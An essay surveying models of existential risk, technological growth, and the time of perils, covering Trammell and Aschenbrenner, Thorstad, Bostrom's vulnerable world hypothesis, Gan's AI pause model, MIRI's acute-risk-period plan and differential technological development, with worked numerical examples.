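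A permanently faster pace can even make otherwise impossible long-term survival possible. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year today and is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology grows steadily, reaching twice its present level after 50 years and three times after 100, the hazard falls too slowly and humanity is certain to perish eventually. If technology instead reaches four times its present level after 50 years, nine times after 100, and so on, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving indefinitely.

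If humanity is on its way to lasting safety, going faster improves its chances. If it is not, a catastrophe will happen eventually at any speed, but speed can change how long humanity lasts before then. A society that stopped at a hazard of 0.01% a year would survive for 10,000 years on average, while one that hurried on to a permanent hazard of 1% a year would survive for about a hundred. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in such a world. Anyone who shares Thorstad's doubts about lasting safety therefore has a reason to go slowly, though one would miss it by looking only at the chance of surviving forever.

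### Why the hazard might rise and then fall as people get richer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that advanced technology should become safe because people pay more for safety as they get richer. In *Securing posterity* (2020), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner explains that as people consume more, an extra dollar of consumption adds less to their well-being, while they have more to lose by dying. They therefore become willing to give up a larger share of their income to protect their lives. He compares the pandemics of 1918 and 2020. The 1918 pandemic was arguably deadlier and killed younger people, yet American restrictions lasted only about a month on average. He thinks Americans gave up far more in 2020 because they were richer.

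In the 2024 model, A also stands for the most that society could consume. Society actually consumes a fraction x of this and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning dangerous but profitable activities. The hazard is

h = c × A^α × x^β,

where c is a constant and α and β measure how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to safety policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, so technology always makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes. They also assume that β is greater than α. This means that if society keeps its consumption constant and devotes everything it gains from progress to safety, the hazard falls.

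An imaginary planner then chooses x each year to maximise expected well-being, giving less weight to later years. At first the planner gives up no consumption, because it is scarce and the future is not yet worth much, so the hazard rises with technology. Later, some sacrifice becomes worthwhile, even without special concern for the distant future, and the hazard starts to fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. Some have found one in pollution, which rose as Western countries industrialised and fell once people were rich enough to want clean air.

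Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value to them of an extra dollar, and when γ is 1.5, it reduces that value by about 65%. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard eventually falls by a constant percentage a year and humanity may survive indefinitely. If γ is 1, the hazard keeps falling, but its sum over time grows without limit. If γ is less than 1, the hazard levels off above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from the economic literature.

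They run a simulation with growth of 2% a year and a hazard that stands at 0.1% a year today. The hazard rises for about another 25 years and then declines, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. Their formula for the long-run rate of decline,

growth rate × (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1),

gives only 0.4% a year with the values they use (α = 1 and β = 2), so the hazard takes about 170 years to halve. The 25 years of rising hazard contribute about 0.03 to a cumulative risk of about 0.43. More than nine tenths of the danger therefore comes after the peak, and humanity would need roughly nine centuries from then to bring the remaining risk below 1%. Passing the peak is a long way from reaching existential security.

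In this simulation, a leap forward of ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. That is a large benefit by Bostrom's exchange rate between risk and delay. But if Ord is right about how much work even a one-year advance would take, a ten-year leap would take an enormous amount of work.

Expecting growth can make people safer before the growth happens, because people who expect to be richer have more to lose from a catastrophe and should accept stricter rules now. Aschenbrenner calculates in his essay that doubling everyone's consumption might increase concern about catastrophe as much as reducing the rate at which people discount the future from 2% to 1.4%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a different lesson from such models. If richer societies have good reason to put safety ahead of growth, safety may deserve more attention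 than faster growth.

### When the danger comes from the steps themselves

The argument changes if developing a technology is more dangerous than having it. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball destroys the civilisation that draws it. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an EA Forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, pointed out that drawing faster does not change the chance that a ball is black, so the same disasters would happen sooner.

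Trammell and Aschenbrenner examine this possibility by making the yearly hazard proportional to the pace of progress raised to a power, ζ. The time spent at each level is inversely proportional to the pace, so the cumulative risk of passing through a level is proportional to the pace raised to the power ζ − 1. The table shows the effect of doubling the pace while safety policy stays the same.

| ζ | Yearly hazard | Cumulative risk of the crossing |
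|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 29% lower |
| 1 | 2 times as high | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | 41% higher |
| 2 | 4 times as high | 100% higher |

If each experiment has a fixed chance of going wrong, faster progress doesn't change the total risk. It makes the crossing more dangerous only if the risk per year rises by a larger proportion than the pace does. Hanson's shortage of careful thinkers could have this effect, since they would have less time to examine each experiment or learn from the last one. The same EA Forum discussion cites two similar arguments about AI. The researcher Wei Dai argues that safe general AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, so slower growth gives the people working on it more time to catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, argues that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people and gains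 more from extra computing power, so a richer world would speed it up more than work on safe AI.

Safety policy can make speed less dangerous. If several risky experiments happen at once, society has more reason to pay for protection, and some protection covers all of them. With the simulation's values, a brief acceleration after society has begun to pay for safety lowers cumulative risk for any ζ below 5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their equations overstate this benefit. Testing wastewater for new diseases protects against many laboratories at once, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

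Stopping altogether would be the safest course if all the danger came from new technological advances. In the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, where each advance carries its own chance of disaster, a planner with γ above 1 halts technology permanently at some level. But stopping is safe only if existing technology poses no danger.

In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that earlier work on growth and existential risk relied too much on that assumption. They find that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk. According to a passage in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the paper, the safest rate may be finite when the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but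 it stays above zero as long as any state risk exists.

This last result compares growth rates that last forever, so it has little bearing on temporary delays. Zero growth forever is fatal if any state risk remains, but zero growth for ten years at a hazard of 0.1% a year adds only 0.01 to cumulative risk. If people used those ten years to reduce later cumulative risk by more than 0.01, humanity would be safer for having paused. Some commentators have overlooked this. 2PM concludes that slowing technological progress usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely, and *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, uses the 2024 version to suggest that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that their work is no argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes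 people safer.

### A crossing with both kinds of risk

A simple example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of risk combine. Suppose humanity will be safe after a crossing that takes T years. Existing technology poses a state risk of 0.2% a year throughout, and the transition risk adds 20/T in total, so that halving the time doubles it. (This is the case where ζ is 2.) The cumulative risk is

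0.002T + 20/T.

| Length of crossing | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.02 | 2.00 | 13% |
| 50 years | 0.10 | 0.40 | 61% |
| 100 years | 0.20 | 0.20 | 67% |
| 200 years | 0.40 | 0.10 | 61% |
| 1,000 years | 2.00 | 0.02 | 13% |

The best crossing takes 100 years, the length at which the two risks are equal. Going at twice or half that speed lowers the chance of survival by about six percentage points, while going ten times too fast or too slow is disastrous. If existing technology were four times safer, with a hazard of 0.05% a year, the best crossing would take 200 years and the chance of survival would rise to 82%. If the transition risk did not depend on the length of the crossing, the fastest possible crossing would be best.

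Humanity doesn't have to keep the same pace throughout, though. Suppose one stretch has a state risk of 0.4% a year and a transition risk of 2.5/T, and the next has a state risk of 0.1% a year and a transition risk of 10/T. If humanity takes 62.5 years over each, its chance of survival is 60%. If it takes 25 years over the first and 100 over the second, the total time is the same but the chance of survival is 67%. Humanity should hurry where existing technology is the main danger and take more time where the next step is.

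### When protection does not keep up

The case for speed assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample. Suppose technology raises the hazard, while something else, perhaps diplomatic experience or slowly growing trust between governments, lowers it over time regardless of how fast technology advances. In their example, the hazard is the technology level, (1 + t)^k, multiplied by (1 + t)^(−2), where t is time and a larger k means faster progress. The cumulative risk is finite only if k is less than 1.

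Multiplying the hazard by 0.1 gives a cumulative risk of 0.1/(1 − k) for any k below 1. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is then 90% with no progress at all, 82% if k is 0.5, 37% if k is 0.9, and zero if k is 1 or more. In this example, stopping is the safest choice and acceleration can reduce the chance of survival to zero, which is the reverse of what happens when the hazard depends on technology alone. The real world may be closer to this example if humanity's wisdom grows with experience while its power grows with research, as Ord's diagnosis suggests. Speeding up protective technologies without speeding up dangerous ones would avoid the problem.

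Whether wealth leads to safety also depends on how well governments respond. Aschenbrenner concedes in his essay that protection against existential catastrophe benefits the whole world, so each country has an incentive to leave the cost to others, as many have done with climate change. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out regulation and measures that also guard against smaller disasters. But they cite an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that policy on existential risk is far from optimal even for a society that discounts the future at an ordinary rate, and they accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion. A commenter in a copy of the same EA Forum discussion adds that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend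 on dangerous weapons however rich they are.

Thorstad doubts that the link between wealth and safety applies to the most serious dangers. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post about his paper, he considers Aschenbrenner's first model the best argument that the dangerous period will end. But in that model consumption creates the danger, so people can reduce it by consuming less, whereas he thinks the worst risks probably come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their later model, in which technology does raise the hazard directly, is robust to this criticism. However, they still assume that β is greater than α, which means that enough spending can always outweigh the danger of new technology. Nobody knows whether this is true of a pathogen that a small group could make cheaply. Aschenbrenner calls a world in which no amount of spending is enough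 "extremely fragile", and says that people should act as if they do not live in one, since nothing they did could save it in the long run. That advice ignores the possibility that a slower society in such a world might last for centuries before the catastrophe.

A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an EA Forum thread, raises another objection with AI in mind, suggesting that going faster might be a mistake if humanity is at the foot of a very high peak in risk. If the danger is a state risk, going faster still reduces the total risk, however high the peak. A hazard of 5% a year for 50 years leaves an 8% chance of survival, and passing through it in 25 years raises that to 29%. The commenter also makes a more useful suggestion, to flatten the peak by devoting a larger share of resources to safety without slowing growth. Halving the hazard at every level reduces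 cumulative risk exactly as much as doubling the pace, and does not require speeding up the whole world economy.

These objections make the model a poor guide to whether the world should speed up now. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, part of an EA Forum series written with Trammell's input, reaches a similar conclusion about the first version of the model and advises readers not to change their views much because of it. The model does refute the idea that standing still is safe by default. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, another forum post, accepts this but says people can still reasonably disagree about whether to accelerate, to favour protective technologies, or to stop.

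### What people learn during the delay

In Gan's model of AI development, the effect of a delay depends heavily on when it comes and how people use it. The model covers the period from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes a 75% risk of catastrophe at that speed, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. The risk comes from both running the current AI system and advancing to a stronger one, and safety research reduces both dangers.

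If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make matters worse. Gan considers a rule that reserves most computing power for customers and safety research, which stretches the 18 months to 30. If that research is useless, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with each dangerous model for longer and still take the same steps.

The result is very different if a month of safety research at the usual level removes about 8% of all later hazard, the figure Gan derives from the AI Futures Project's judgements. A 12-month pause at the beginning, with the computing power for developing stronger models moved to safety research, then cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Early models are not very dangerous, so pausing at that stage adds little risk, and what researchers learn reduces the hazard from every later model.

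The same pause is much less useful near the end. If safety research continues at its usual level, an extra month of waiting lowers the total risk until about month 16 and raises it after that. By then the current model is very dangerous, and little time remains in the period for new knowledge to reduce the risk. However, some protection may only be possible with stronger models. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of what researchers learn on early models no longer applies to later ones, the best time to begin the pause is around month 9.

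An early pause can help a little even when nobody learns anything from it. In Gan's scenario, the supply of computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. For this reason alone, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. But this assumes the danger of each step does not depend on how fast developers take it. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, the faster progress after the pause could add risk instead.

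All these figures depend on judgements about how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of such research reduces the hazard, which largely determines whether a slower crossing would be safer.

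## What makes a position safe, and whether safety can last

A well-paced crossing is useful only if humanity reaches somewhere safe at the end of it. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom names four things that people would need there:

1. far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgement, than they have now;
2. far greater ability to solve problems of global coordination;
3. far greater technological capabilities and physical resources;
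4. values that have not become corrupted on the way, and have ideally improved.

Coordination and capability give people more futures to choose from. Knowledge and judgement help them foresee what each would be like, and sound values make them want the good ones.

Bostrom chose these conditions because we may not yet know what future would be best. He imagines a fully reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, it could seem wonderful at the time and turn out to be dismal. He therefore wants humanity to reach a position from which wiser people can choose.

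A society can be peaceful and stable without meeting these conditions. If a world government ended war tomorrow but people understood their long-term prospects no better than they do now, humanity would meet only the coordination condition. The order in which a society makes progress also matters. Bostrom suggests that a civilisation that acquires certain technologies before it has enough insight and coordination may always destroy itself, so the shortest path to the goal may not be the best one.

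Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on its launch pad or coast through space for a long time, but in between it burns fuel that will soon run out. If the pilot throttled back to hover, the rocket would stay in place until the fuel ran out and then crash. The pilot does better to burn fuel faster for a while and escape Earth's gravity. Bostrom concludes that humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory, meaning a course of development with a high probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, rather than a state it could merely remain in for some time, which may be a trap.

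The two-stage strategy therefore requires more than reaching a stable position and stopping there. A world that froze its technology at a hazard of 0.1% a year might seem safe for centuries, but we could not expect it to last. Bostrom adds that the longer the period one considers, the less likely humanity is to stay at a middling level of technology throughout, and that it will eventually either reach technological maturity or collapse. The time for patience comes once humanity has reached a position it can sustain.

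The orbit analogy is seriously limited because engineers know that orbits exist and how much fuel it takes to reach one, whereas Bostrom says that the problem of minimising existential risk has no known solution. If lasting safety is impossible, humanity has no stable position to aim for.

### Why the strategy needs the danger to end

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows how much depends on whether safety lasts. His basic model, taken from Ord, gives every century the same value v and the same extinction risk r. Suppose people can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in any later century.

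The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything that follows, which adds up to v/r. The expected gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The starting level doesn't matter because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but a shorter future to save. Eliminating this century's risk entirely gains only one century.

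If people can instead cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, a high starting risk makes the cut less valuable. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.01v/r, which is half the value of a century when the risk is 2% and a twentieth when it is 20%. A high estimate, such as Ord's one in six, therefore weakens the case for putting existential risk first if the risk will stay that high, which is a problem for anyone who cites such an estimate to support that priority.

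The problem remains even if later centuries are better than this one. Thorstad considers a future in which the nth century from now is n² times as valuable as the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 5 million present centuries if the risk is 0.02% per century, but only 4.5 if it is 20%. Faster growth makes the whole future worth more, but it puts most of the value in distant centuries, which humanity is unlikely to reach if the risk stays high.

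The result changes completely if the danger ends. Suppose it lasts for N centuries, including this one, with risk r in each, and the risk then drops to s per century for good. The safe period is worth v(1 − s)/s, but to enjoy it humanity has to survive the remaining N − 1 dangerous centuries as well as this one. The gain from cutting this century's risk is then approximately

f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s,

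plus a small amount, never more than v, for the dangerous centuries themselves. The table gives Thorstad's results for a cut of one tenth when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century. The unit is the value of one century like the present.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
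| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

With no drop in risk, the same cut is worth 0.1. The strategy therefore depends on the time of perils being real, short, and followed by very low risk. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger for a weekend, with a long and happy life expected afterwards, and so has a 64% chance of surviving and should do a great deal to improve it. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

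Thorstad doubts that humanity's danger will end in this way. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful, so by their own reasoning the risk should rise. To justify expecting it to fall, they have to identify something that will make humanity far better at managing what it invents.

### Defensive technology

Technology that protects people may help make a position safe. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) says that a vulnerability opens when someone discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction, and closes when people can afford enough protection to keep the damage tolerable. For instance, better monitoring of disease outbreaks would help against both natural and engineered pandemics.

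Some vulnerabilities may be permanent. Bostrom thinks there may never be a technology that adequately protects cities against nuclear weapons, and attack might keep its advantage over defence with other weapons too, even at technological maturity. Defences can also create new dangers. Thorstad's example is a system for deflecting asteroids, which could also be used to push one towards the Earth. Ord and others fear that military and mining uses would add more risk than the system removed. Large asteroids hit the Earth so rarely that even a small chance of misuse could outweigh the protection.

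### Institutions that persist

Ord places much of his hope in institutions and habits that keep working for centuries. In *The Precipice*, he argues that risk may keep falling without ever greater effort, because some work reduces the risk in many centuries at once. This work consists of gaining a better understanding of the dangers, making civilisation more patient and prudent, and building institutions that take each new risk seriously from the start. He also suggests that the supply of dangerous inventions may be limited, so later centuries would bring few new hazards once people had made most of the possible discoveries.

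The point about a limited supply is stronger for transition risk than for state risk. If humanity has already taken every dangerous step, it will not have to take them again. But people will still know how to make a deadly pathogen, and each generation will have to prevent its use.

Thorstad thinks the appeal to growing wisdom lacks detail. He accepts that citizens' assemblies and official commissioners for future generations have made some governments more patient, for instance about the climate. But voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are, and he sees nothing in current trends strong enough to reduce risk many times over. Some of Ord's sympathisers also want more detail. In questions for his 2021 *AMA* ("ask me anything") on the EA Forum, one reader asked for the best reasons to believe that existential security is achievable, and another had not found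 the book's reasons especially compelling or detailed.

Institutions also fail sometimes. Suppose one removes the hazard completely while it works, but collapses after 200 years on average and takes 20 years to rebuild. If the hazard is 0.1% a year during rebuilding, humanity would be in danger one year in eleven and would survive for about 11,000 years on average. That is eleven times longer than with no institution, but far short of the billion years assumed in the case for patience. For safety to last, the periods without protection would have to become rarer or less dangerous over time.

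The economist Tyler Cowen has a similar worry about war. He grants that the chance of a very violent war may be falling every year, but says that "if you let the clock tick out" for long enough, one will happen (quoted in an earlier *AMA* for Ord, from 2020). This follows only if the yearly chance falls so slowly that the chances for all future years add up to infinity. But Cowen's point is hard to dismiss, because nobody can observe whether a small yearly chance is falling fast enough.

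### Settlement beyond Earth

Sagan hoped that settling other worlds would end the time of perils. Self-sustaining settlements would protect humanity against asteroids, supervolcanoes and other disasters confined to one planet. But Thorstad points out that natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total existential risk.

The larger dangers could follow people into space. Thorstad doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would stop a superintelligent machine that controlled the whole Earth, and suggests that a group able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could also carry it to Mars. He accepts that settlements many light years apart would be safer, since they might have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading from elsewhere, but people will not live that far apart for many millennia. He also cites writers who think settling space would raise the risk by leading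 to new military conflicts.

The benefit of spreading out depends on whether a single danger can destroy every settlement. Suppose there are ten settlements, each with a 1% chance per century of being wiped out by something local, and survivors always resettle the empty ones. The chance of losing all ten to local disasters in the same century is one in 10²⁰. But if there is also a 0.1% chance per century of a disaster that destroys every settlement, humanity will last 1,000 centuries on average, and adding more settlements will not help.

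A commenter in the 2020 *AMA* mentions a related mathematical result. If the risk of extinction for a population of a given size never falls below some minimum, the population must either grow without limit or die out. Humanity can reach only a finite number of galaxies, so it cannot grow without limit. Settlement could still delay extinction for an enormously long time, but people would need something else as well to make the risk fall towards zero.

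### Global coordination and the vulnerable world

Better coordination between states would reduce the hazards from conflict, such as nuclear war and arms races. Thorstad doubts that it would reduce them enough. A country with 5% of the world's population already has a stake in the survival of that 5%, so merging all countries into one could make survival at most twenty times as important to those in charge. He thinks the strategy needs a fall in risk orders of magnitude greater than that.

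This calculation leaves out much of what coordination does. Two governments in an arms race may both care a great deal about survival, and each may arm because it cannot trust the other. A reliable agreement would make both safer without making either care more about survival. But such agreements are hard to reach even when everyone sees the danger. Bostrom observes that both superpowers accepted that the nuclear threat was real during the Cold War, and that removing all or most of the weapons could have saved them more than ten trillion dollars. After decades of effort, they managed only limited disarmament.

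Agreements between states would also leave the danger from individuals and small groups, which Bostrom illustrates with an imaginary history. In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would soon have had the same idea. Governments could have banned research in nuclear physics, but the ban would have made people curious about its purpose. They could have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but only after some cities were in ruins. Humanity avoided this because a real bomb happens to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make.

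Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups within their borders from breaking the law. States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

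Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. This is much less severe than an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity would survive. He regards its truth as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

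Mass destruction by individuals is only one kind of vulnerability. Others arise when whichever state attacks first gains a decisive advantage, when billions of people each profit a little from something ruinous when all of them do it, or when a new technology has a disastrous effect that nobody foresaw.

Changing people's motives would do little about the individual attackers. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon and could not be deterred. He estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, and it could be anything from one to many thousands. If each power of ten in that range is equally likely, halving the number of potential attackers helps only when the number required lies between the old total and the new one.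 That interval covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 10% of a range of three powers of ten and 5% of a range of six.

Bostrom concludes that a general remedy has two parts. The first is preventive policing good enough to catch anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck, AI software analyses the recordings in real time, and officers investigate anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. The second part is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when the stakes are highest. Neither part is enough alone, because policing within countries would not stop governments from attacking one another, and a treaty against a deadly pathogen could fail if one member did not monitor its own laboratories.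 He thinks the two together would make it safe to continue developing technology in most of the cases he considers.

Responding to the paper before its publication, Hanson (2018) doubts in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom's argument allows for such doubts, because he says the strength of the reason for building these powers is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

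### When safety measures become permanent

A system that can stop any attack can also stop any rebellion. Bostrom acknowledges that universal surveillance could protect despots and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In his 2013 paper, he listed a repressive global regime among the existential risks that such powers would create, and suggested that surveillance combined with mind-altering drugs might make such a regime impossible to overthrow.

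The remedy could therefore work against his own conditions for a good position. It provides coordination, but he notes that people who believe everything they say is on record may become guarded and conventional. Such a society would find it hard to improve its judgement or its values. MacAskill and Assadi's example of an authoritarian world government shows that gaining coordination this way can be a bad trade even if the government never becomes murderous.

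Suppose that extinction risk is 1% per century, and that surveillance would cut it to 0.1% but add a 0.5% chance per century that a tyranny takes over the system and can never be removed. The total existential risk would fall from 1% to 0.6% per century, so the expected time before a catastrophe would rise from 100 centuries to 167. On these figures surveillance is an improvement, but it doesn't provide existential security, because the constant risk of tyranny accumulates over time.

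Waiting until the danger is obvious would avoid some of these drawbacks, but Bostrom doubts there would be time. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments could then have only days or even hours to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He suggests they might build one in advance and leave most of its powers unused, but admits that this would make oppression more likely, because the system would be ready for whoever took control of it.

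Critics and defenders of Bostrom disagree about how far he endorses all this. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an EA Forum post that attacks the surveillance remedy, concedes after a reader's complaint that Bostrom offers one consideration in favour of surveillance and no overall verdict, but still holds that this narrower claim is wrong. Bostrom says in the paper that he makes no judgement about the balance of the arguments.

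Measures taken in the first stage of the two-stage strategy could rule out the second. A reader asked Ord in the 2020 *AMA* whether humanity might have to lock certain things in to become safe, and so never get its long reflection. The reader had in mind either permanent totalitarianism or a world in which norms of extreme caution stifle free thought. The second would leave Bostrom's rocket hovering even if nobody intended any harm.

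*The Precipice* contains part of an answer. Ord counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so a world that used it to prevent extinction would not have reached existential security. He also says that existential security doesn't require zero risk, and that attempts to achieve zero "may well be counter-productive". A government that accepts this has less reason to watch everyone all the time. But this answer mostly just defines the outcome to avoid, and people who set up a surveillance system cannot know whether their successors will be able to dismantle it.

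### Aligned AI and the acute risk period

Advanced AI is the one proposed source of safety that might help with nearly every hazard on Ord's list. Bostrom suggests that risk could be extremely low once humanity has safely reached technological maturity, partly because superintelligent advisers could foresee dangers and plan against them. The main remaining danger might then come from outside, for instance from hostile extraterrestrials. AI could also enforce agreements that human institutions would eventually let lapse.

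But people would first have to create such AI safely. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), Ord explains his one-in-ten figure for AI. He saw a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within a century, and a 20% chance that, if they did, humanity would lose control of its future. On that estimate, using AI to become safe means accepting a 20% risk of catastrophe. If everything else posed a risk of 0.1% a year, the total would take more than 220 years to reach 20%.

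The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, described a plan in 2017 that resembles the two-stage strategy on a smaller scale. The plan begins with an "acute risk period", in which somebody could destroy the world soon after learning how to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Developers would make their first such system reliable enough for one limited but powerful task, without trying to give it a complete understanding of human values. They would use it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system. A "stable period" would follow, in which people could take their time over the much harder problem of what advanced AI should ultimately do.

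Yudkowsky, who has argued for a plan of this kind, expects that even if things go well, only three months to two years will pass between the first few groups having such AI and too many having it. His example of a sufficiently powerful task is using microscopic machines to melt all the world's specialised AI chips. He offers this only to show the scale of what would be necessary and says he does not intend to do it.

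If the plan worked, it would remove the danger from other AI systems. It would not reduce the risk of pandemics or nuclear war unless the people in control also used their AI against those. It would also create a new danger, because whoever could stop everyone else from building AI would in effect be a world government. Critics add that a ban on one type of chip would not work forever, since people can compute in other ways, and that the people in charge would be tempted to use their power for other purposes.

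Supporters of the plan accept that these risks are serious, but reply that a group that tried to give its first AI a complete set of human values would take just as much control of the future and have less time to find its mistakes. They think the limited task lets humanity wait until it feels ready to go further. That is a good reason to prefer the plan to a rushed attempt at the final goal, but it doesn't show that a small group could hold such power for decades without abusing it.

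Thorstad mentions but does not assess the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He says the questions it raises are too difficult for one paper. So even if his doubts about wisdom, wealth and space settlement are justified, the danger might still end.

AI also bears on his assumption that the risk is the same every century. On Ord's figures, AI accounts for more than half of the total risk, and much of that comes from a transition that humanity makes only once. Getting through the transition would not be enough by itself, because the other risks on Ord's list add up to about 9% over a hundred years. If they stayed at that level, the whole future would be worth only about ten centuries like this one, so AI would have to reduce those risks as well.

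### How much doubt the strategy can bear

The strategy does not require confidence that the time of perils is real. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk will stay at 20% per century for two centuries and then fall to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. By Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries in the first case and a tenth of a century in the second, so its expected value is about 16 centuries. Even if the first case has a probability of only 0.6%, the cut is worth about one century.

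This reply is persuasive if the probability of lasting safety is 10%, but less so if the probability is very small. Nearly all the expected value would then come from a very unlikely outcome, and Tarsney warns about reasoning that depends on such outcomes. Thorstad has shown that familiar trends do not make lasting safety likely, but not that it is unlikely enough to ignore.

The same model also shows which kind of work the strategy should favour. Suppose people could reduce the risk in every century, including this one, by a fraction f. Thorstad calculates that the gain would be

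f/(1 − f) × v/r.

If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting every century's risk by 10%, to 18%, gains only five ninths of a century. Cutting it by 90%, to 2%, gains 45 centuries, and cutting it by 99.5%, to 0.1%, gains 995. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the last part of the reduction, and stopping at 2% secures less than a twentieth of the gain from reaching 0.1%.

Thorstad knows of no action available today that would eliminate risk across all future centuries, and he thinks it implausible that institutions founded now will still have an effect millions of years later. Matthew Rendall, who criticises Thorstad's treatment of space settlement, shares some of this pessimism. In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), he suspects that humanity's long-run prospects are poor without "a real game-changer", and does not think that dealing with individual risks will solve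 the problem. If he is right, work on the most urgent dangers is valuable mainly because it keeps humanity alive long enough to find something that lowers all of them.

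## Building protection before dangerous capability

People may be able to choose the order in which inventions arrive, even if nobody can yet lower every risk at once. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called this differential technological development. He thought nobody could reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because too many independent groups could develop it and any ban could be evaded. But governments and funders can affect how fast each technology advances. He wanted them to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostic tests while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

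The order in which technologies arrive matters even if all of them are eventually invented. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and adequate protection against it in 30, and that the risk to humanity's survival in between is 1% a year. The table shows how different changes affect humanity's chance of surviving the gap.

| Change | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Chance of survival |
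|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 30 | 82% |
| All progress twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 15 | 90% |
| Danger ten years later | Year 20 | Year 30 | 90% |
| Protection ten years sooner | Year 10 | Year 20 | 90% |
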